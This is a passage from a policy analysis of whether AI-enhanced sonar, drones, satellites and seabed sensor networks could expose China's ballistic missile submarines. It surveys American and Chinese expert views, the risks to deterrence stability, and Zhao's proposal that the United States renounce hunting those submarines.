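Stefanick's estimate is for the areas where American SSBNs patrol, and China's bastions are smaller. The same spacing would require about 30,000 drones across the three million square kilometres in his search scenario, or 6,000 in one SSBN's region. The number of drones needed depends on how far apart they can communicate without being detected. Doubling that distance would cut the number to a quarter, but Stefanick thinks even 10 km would require a transmission loud enough for the SSBN to detect.

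Drones could still help in simpler ways. Stefanick thinks they could lay mines, place sensors and carry out basic searches. A few drones listening outside Longpo could in principle signal to an attack submarine when to start trailing. But China would be looking for them, and could support its own drones from the nearby shore.

### Which side benefits more

Stefanick argues that any improvement from neural networks is more likely to help the side protecting SSBNs. One reason is that China can keep sensors on the seabed in its own waters, record how the background noise changes and check the software's reports against the known movements of its own vessels. American software would have to work in waters where the United States cannot collect data as freely. The Kerguelen results support this argument, because the networks worked best in the kind of noise they were trained on.

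The advantage is less clear in recordings of the submarines themselves. The United States has only a few Jins to record, but China must train its software on American attack submarines, which are quieter and therefore harder to record. Knowing the local noise well does not fully make up for having few recordings of the target.

China could also use AI to produce decoy sounds. A hunter might learn to dismiss a recording that China plays repeatedly, but generative AI could create many variations of it. Stefanick expects this to improve decoys but not transform them, since simple recordings already work. Rapid retraining of the kind Lockheed describes could help the hunter recognise a decoy the next time. But an operator would first have to identify the decoy, and China could then change the sound.

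Stefanick's argument rests mainly on geography and logistics, not on experiments that compare the two sides. It is strongest if both have similar technology.

### What a large lead in AI could change

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) considers what would happen if one side were far ahead in AI. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that finding every submarine has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, because much of that cost is engineering, testing and paperwork. His example is the star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

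A country with a large lead in AI could then afford huge numbers of satellites. Some would look for submarine wakes with radar, and others would look for submarines down to a depth of 200 metres with lidar, which measures reflected laser light. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, so underwater drones with better autonomy would have to keep track of them. A country without the same AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

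His argument about cost is more convincing than his argument about detection. More radar satellites would scan each patch of sea more often, but a slow, deep submarine would still leave very little trace on the surface. For lidar, Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need a laser of about two kilowatts, firing 2,000 pulses a second, to hit a submarine three times as it passed overhead. Lower costs could make many of these satellites affordable, but clouds and murky water would still block their lasers, and any object about 10 metres across could cause a false alarm.

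Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, responded to this type of argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy agreed that AI might track submarines better by combining sonar, magnetic and radar data with intelligence reports. But he said that making even part of the ocean transparent would take an enormous number of drones, and that an opponent could sabotage sensors, jam signals and use decoys. He drew partly on Stefanick's paper, so his technical objections are not fully independent of it.

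They also question whether an attacker could be certain enough to strike. To disarm China, the United States would have to locate its mobile missile launchers and silos as well as its submarines, all at the same time. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. A president who doubted it might not risk an attack, even if the system was right.

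The disagreement depends largely on how quickly AI improves and how long an opponent has to respond. Winter-Levy accepts that submarines could become vulnerable for a time, as Soviet submarines did when the United States became good at tracking them between the 1960s and 1980s. Lalwani said that a very rapid takeoff in AI could change the calculation. Pimpale's scenario would apply to China only if the American lead were large enough to outweigh China's advantages near its own coast. If the lead were smaller, China could also use AI to make cheaper decoys, drones and sensors.

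Pimpale warns that even before anyone builds these systems, governments may come to believe that AI will make their nuclear forces vulnerable. They may then build more weapons and give themselves less time to decide whether to use them.

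## How Chinese and American strategists see the threat

Chinese analysts worried about American underwater drones years before anyone had shown that a drone could follow a ballistic missile submarine. Zhao traces this worry to events near Hainan and to the US Navy's planning documents. China has captured foreign drones close to the island, and its security agencies suspect the drones were mapping the seabed, measuring water conditions and watching Chinese warships. Some analysts fear that such drones could also spy on ballistic missile submarines or even attack them.

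### Zhao's argument about drones

The US Navy's 2004 plan for underwater drones caused concern in China because it listed "hold at risk" as a mission, which meant "monitoring all the submarines that exit a port or transit a chokepoint", presumably so that American forces could trail them and, if necessary, sink them. According to the plan, drones would help because large American attack submarines struggle in shallow water near an enemy coast, so a submarine that dives close to its home port can stay out of their reach.

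In 2009 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied for the US Navy how drones could detect submarines leaving port, using China's Jianggezhuang base as its example. It concluded that a drone moving at half a knot could form an effective barrier outside the port if it could detect and identify submarines about 230 metres away. A drone with that range covers a strip less than 500 metres wide, so the idea depends on submarines leaving through a narrow channel. RAND's case was hypothetical, but satellites had often spotted ballistic missile submarines at the base.

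Even so, Zhao reports that most Chinese experts do not expect drones and better sensors to overturn the balance between hiding submarines and finding them. They think the outcome depends on how much each side invests and how well it uses the technology, since drones can also protect an SSBN. An SSBN could send out small, quiet drones to listen for attack submarines, giving it time to get away. A drone could also rise towards the surface, collect messages from a satellite and pass them down a fibre-optic cable, letting the SSBN stay deep. Other drones could imitate an SSBN to draw the hunters away. However, a large group of drones might reveal roughly where the submarine is.

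Zhao sees more danger in the near term, because China started behind. Xu Yuru, a leading Chinese specialist, wrote in the late 2000s that the country's research on uncrewed surface vessels had only just begun. Other Chinese experts still described a large gap with the United States in 2012. American drones might therefore threaten Chinese SSBNs before China could counter them, but the American advantage would become less clear as China caught up.

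China has since caught up in some respects. *China's Undersea Strategy*, Michael Horowitz's 2026 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reported that China was testing two drone designs about 40 metres long in the South China Sea by autumn 2025. They have a claimed range of 18,500 km, compared with 12,000 km for the American Orca, which is 26 metres long. Horowitz cautions that the drones may not perform as well as claimed, and Erickson says Chinese naval experts generally assume that China still lags behind the United States. But the Orca is years late, so the period of danger that Zhao foresaw may be ending before the United States can exploit it.

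### Chinese writing on AI

In his chapter on future technology, Zhao discusses drones and sensors but makes no claims about machine learning. Some Chinese authors have since written about AI. They expect it to endanger China's submarines if the United States uses it, and to help protect them if China does.

Ding and Jiang (2025) argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* that American military AI harms stability between China and the United States. They say AI-aided surveillance could make China's missile bases and SSBNs easier to find and destroy, which would weaken its ability to retaliate. AI could also improve American bombers and missile defences. Together, these changes might tempt Washington to strike first. Ding and Jiang want China to respond by building up its own military AI while promoting international rules for the technology.

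Their article shows that Chinese scholars take the danger seriously, but it gives little evidence that the danger is real. They mention SSBNs only briefly in this argument and do not discuss sonar. Their most relevant example is a series of American military experiments, which they say included predicting the movements of submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads.

Three Chinese naval officers describe the threat more specifically, although they attribute it to the whole American surveillance system and not to AI. Their article appeared in the November 2023 issue of *Military Art*, an internal journal of the Chinese armed forces, and Ryan Martinson of the US Naval War College summarised it in *Exposed Undersea*. The officers think American forces are extremely likely to detect Chinese submarines leaving port, and fairly likely to detect them in China's coastal seas. They say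 this surveillance weakens China's sea-based deterrent, and accuse the United States of seeking "unilateral transparency", in which it can see under water and China cannot.

Martinson gives their views weight because they have access to classified intelligence and were writing for colleagues. But they were also arguing for more spending on countermeasures, which gave them a reason to stress the danger. Their estimates cover Chinese submarines in general, including diesel-electric boats. Detecting a submarine outside a port is also much easier than trailing it for weeks.

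The officers also think the United States has too few ships, aircraft and submarines to watch all of the East and South China Seas at all times. They recommend hiding submarines in bad weather and warm currents, covering their movements with merchant ships, and cutting or jamming American sensors. They also want China to use AI to find, identify and destroy the parts of the American system, especially small, quiet objects that are probably drones.

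Other Chinese work is also optimistic about AI. Chen, in *China's plan to use artificial intelligence to boost the thinking skills*, described a programme to add AI to the old computers on China's nuclear submarines, citing a senior scientist who worked on it. The simulated submarine-hunting system that DW covered in 2025 would also help China defend its own waters. These few publications cannot represent Chinese opinion as a whole, but they all present further development of China's own technology as the response to American technology.

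### China's seabed sensors

China is developing a large sensor network that its planners call the Transparent Ocean. According to Horowitz, it would rely mainly on cabled listening arrays and observatories on the seabed. Buoys would relay their data by satellite, mobile network or sound, and ships, aircraft and satellites would add observations. AI software known as the "Deep Blue Brain" would combine all this data to locate American submarines. Horowitz says the system is still in research and prototyping. He thinks AI is unlikely to make the ocean transparent because communicating under water is so difficult.

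Erickson points out that China can hinder American submarines without making the whole ocean transparent. It only has to detect a limited number of them, or make them less effective, in certain areas in and around the First Island Chain. He compares another project, the Underwater Great Wall, to SOSUS, the seabed listening system the United States built during the Cold War. The Chinese project concentrates on the approaches enemy submarines are most likely to use. Outside the island chain, China has far fewer sensors and patrol aircraft. Erickson also suspects that Chinese forces would struggle to combine data from underwater arrays, other sensors and intercepted signals in real time, and he does not expect their new technology to shift the undersea balance in the near term.

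In 2017, Chinese state media announced a plan to spend more than two billion yuan (about $300 million) over five years on a network of seabed sensors in the East and South China Seas. Horowitz and Erickson discuss such networks mainly as a threat to American submarines in a war over Taiwan. Zhao argues that they could also help protect China's SSBNs by revealing the attack submarines that hunt them. If the sensors detected an American submarine, commanders could send aircraft towards it and order the SSBN to move away.

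China's artificial islands could support anti-submarine patrols. Zhao notes that the hangars on Subi Reef, in the Spratly Islands, are large enough for China's most advanced anti-submarine aircraft. Chinese analysts estimate that patrols over the waters between Subi Reef and Woody Island, further north, would be four times as efficient if aircraft flew from both rather than from Woody Island alone.

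Getting a warning to the SSBN is harder, because only very low radio frequencies reach a submarine at depth. China reportedly finished its first military transmitter of this kind in 2009, and a nuclear submarine received its messages a year later. But transmitters on land are fixed targets for precision weapons, and a submarine has to come close to the surface to use a satellite. In a war, China's sensors could therefore still be working after its SSBNs had stopped receiving warnings from them.

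### What American officers and analysts want

American experts disagree about whether their navy should hunt China's SSBNs. In 2018 testimony that Zhao quotes, Fanell wanted the navy to "follow closely enough to be ready to sink them" if they tried to launch. Some experts support this because missiles are hard to intercept once a submarine has launched them. Others support threatening SSBNs because they think it would force China to use its attack submarines as guards, leaving fewer to attack American ships. Zhao calls this second argument a minority view without apparent official support, although the United States openly used the tactic against the Soviet Union.

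Zhao suspects that some officers also want to preserve the option of a first strike. If China's SSBNs were secure, an American attack could no longer remove China's ability to retaliate. The United States faced a similar change in the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union deployed its Yankee-class SSBNs, and the US Navy put large resources into hunting them. Habit may also matter, because American submarine crews have trained for decades to trail Soviet and Russian SSBNs, and without orders to the contrary the navy may have done the same with China's.

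According to Zhao, most analysts in Washington think the United States should not try to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and very likely could not eliminate it anyway. Barry Posen, an American political scientist who studied the campaign against Soviet SSBNs in the 1980s, concluded that political leaders had to control such operations to avoid catastrophe.

Some analysts also doubt that new technology will make the navy much better at finding submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar offers a real improvement in detection, and an incremental one. Sanchez concludes that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to SSBN forces that are "currently survivable". This is less reassuring for China than for the United States,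 because analysts dispute whether the Jin class is survivable now.

Official American policy has been ambiguous. The Obama administration committed to maintaining strategic stability with China, which Beijing understood as a promise not to undermine its ability to retaliate. The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review mentioned strategic stability only in general terms. Zhao found no clear civilian policy on hunting Chinese SSBNs at that time, although the navy had publicized its efforts to track them. These positions predate the JL-3's deployment and the growth of China's arsenal to more than 600 warheads, so they are a weak guide to American intentions in 2026.

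### Why belief matters even if detection fails

Chinese leaders cannot know how well American sonar works. If they believe the United States can find their SSBNs, they may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

Because China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, it could lose a Jin and its 12 nuclear missiles to an ordinary American torpedo and be unable to respond with nuclear weapons without breaking its word. Zhao argues that this could encourage an enemy to trail SSBNs, which would put pressure on Beijing to add an exception to the promise. But an exception would make the SSBNs more threatening during a conventional war and give the US Navy a stronger reason to hunt them. In 2018 Zhao saw no sign that China was reconsidering the promise because of its submarines. Leaders who feared losing the submarines might also be tempted to launch early, or to let crews fire without a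 new order in some circumstances.

Tactical ASW against China's attack submarines could also threaten its SSBNs by accident. The two types share the Hainan base, and Wu worries that they are hard to tell apart under water. Some American experts believe they also share communications systems. If the United States destroyed a transmitter to cut off China's attack submarines, Beijing might think the strike was meant to isolate the SSBNs before a first strike. Some Chinese analysts have proposed putting conventional anti-ship missiles on SSBNs, which would give the US Navy a reason to sink them that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

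Drones can cause a confrontation in peacetime. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, despite protests from the US survey ship operating it. Some Chinese analysts later argued that the navy was protecting its SSBNs. They thought suspicion alone could justify the seizure, whether or not the drone had come near a submarine. A commentary on an account run by the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* claimed that drones had no right to freedom of navigation, so China could seize them in its coastal waters.

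Existing rules would do little to prevent another incident. In 2014, 21 Pacific countries adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea, under which crews communicate by radio, light, flags and sound. An underwater drone cannot easily use any of these. A Chinese commander who finds one near an SSBN therefore has to either accept the risk of leaving it alone or capture or destroy it. Zhao says the 2016 seizure strengthened Beijing's conviction that it had to invest in its own drones.

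In the longer term, fear for its submarines gives China a reason to build more of them, with longer-range missiles. Zhu Chenghu, a retired Chinese general, argued that China should keep three to five SSBNs on patrol at all times, which Zhao estimates would require a fleet of about eight to fifteen. Under the Cold War rule of five attack submarines for each SSBN, the United States would need 25, about half its present fleet, to trail five SSBNs at once. That would give it a reason to build more. The US Navy raised its target from 48 attack submarines to 66 in 2016, although Zhao could not establish how much Chinese SSBNs influenced the decision. It is equally hard to say how much of China's nuclear build-up comes from fear for its submarines, because China also worries about American missile defences.

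### Zhao's proposal to renounce strategic ASW

Zhao's main recommendation is that American political leaders decide against strategic ASW towards China and order the navy to comply. Ideally, Washington would declare publicly that it does not and will not hunt Chinese SSBNs. It could also say this privately. He hopes the promise would discourage China from keeping as many SSBNs as possible at sea, protecting them aggressively or giving their crews authority to launch.

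China could not verify the promise. Zhao accepts that distrust and the secrecy of submarine operations make a formal, verifiable treaty unrealistic. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scholars proposed banning active sonar, creating sanctuaries for SSBNs and limiting the number of attack submarines at sea, but neither government endorsed these ideas. AI would make verification even harder because, as Ding and Jiang note, military AI consists largely of software, which a country can hide in ordinary computing facilities and change quickly. And the same sonar software could help an American crew find either an attack submarine or an SSBN.

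Zhao suggests that the United States could avoid sending large anti-submarine forces into the South China Sea when it has no aircraft carriers or other valuable ships there to protect. China would be able to see the aircraft and surface ships, but often not the submarines. Its growing seabed network might eventually detect enough submarines to provide a partial check. In return, Zhao suggests that China could stop its attack submarines from imitating the sound of SSBNs, though it would be giving up an easy form of protection for a promise it could not fully check.

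An unverifiable promise not to trail SSBNs in peacetime could still change what the US Navy does. If American submarines stopped trailing them, they would enter a crisis without knowing where the SSBNs were, and their crews would have less practice at following them. This would remove what Stefanick considers the most plausible threat to SSBNs. Officers who share Fanell's view would object because the United States would lose its best chance of sinking an SSBN before it fired.

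America's allies might object too. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States to deter nuclear attacks on them, and they may doubt that it would risk its own cities to defend them. A promise to leave China's SSBNs alone could deepen that doubt, because it would imply that the United States accepts its vulnerability to Chinese retaliation. Zhao therefore offers a weaker alternative, in which the United States would only acknowledge that China's SSBNs contribute to strategic stability. He also wants China to rule out nuclear attacks on Japan and South Korea explicitly.

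The weaker statement would be easier for allies to accept, but it would not require the navy to stop trailing anything. Nobody could verify China's assurance to Japan and South Korea. The allies have more reason to worry now than when Zhao wrote, because the JL-3 can reach part of the continental United States from the Bohai Sea. An American promise would also not bind Japan, whose own forces watch the straits.
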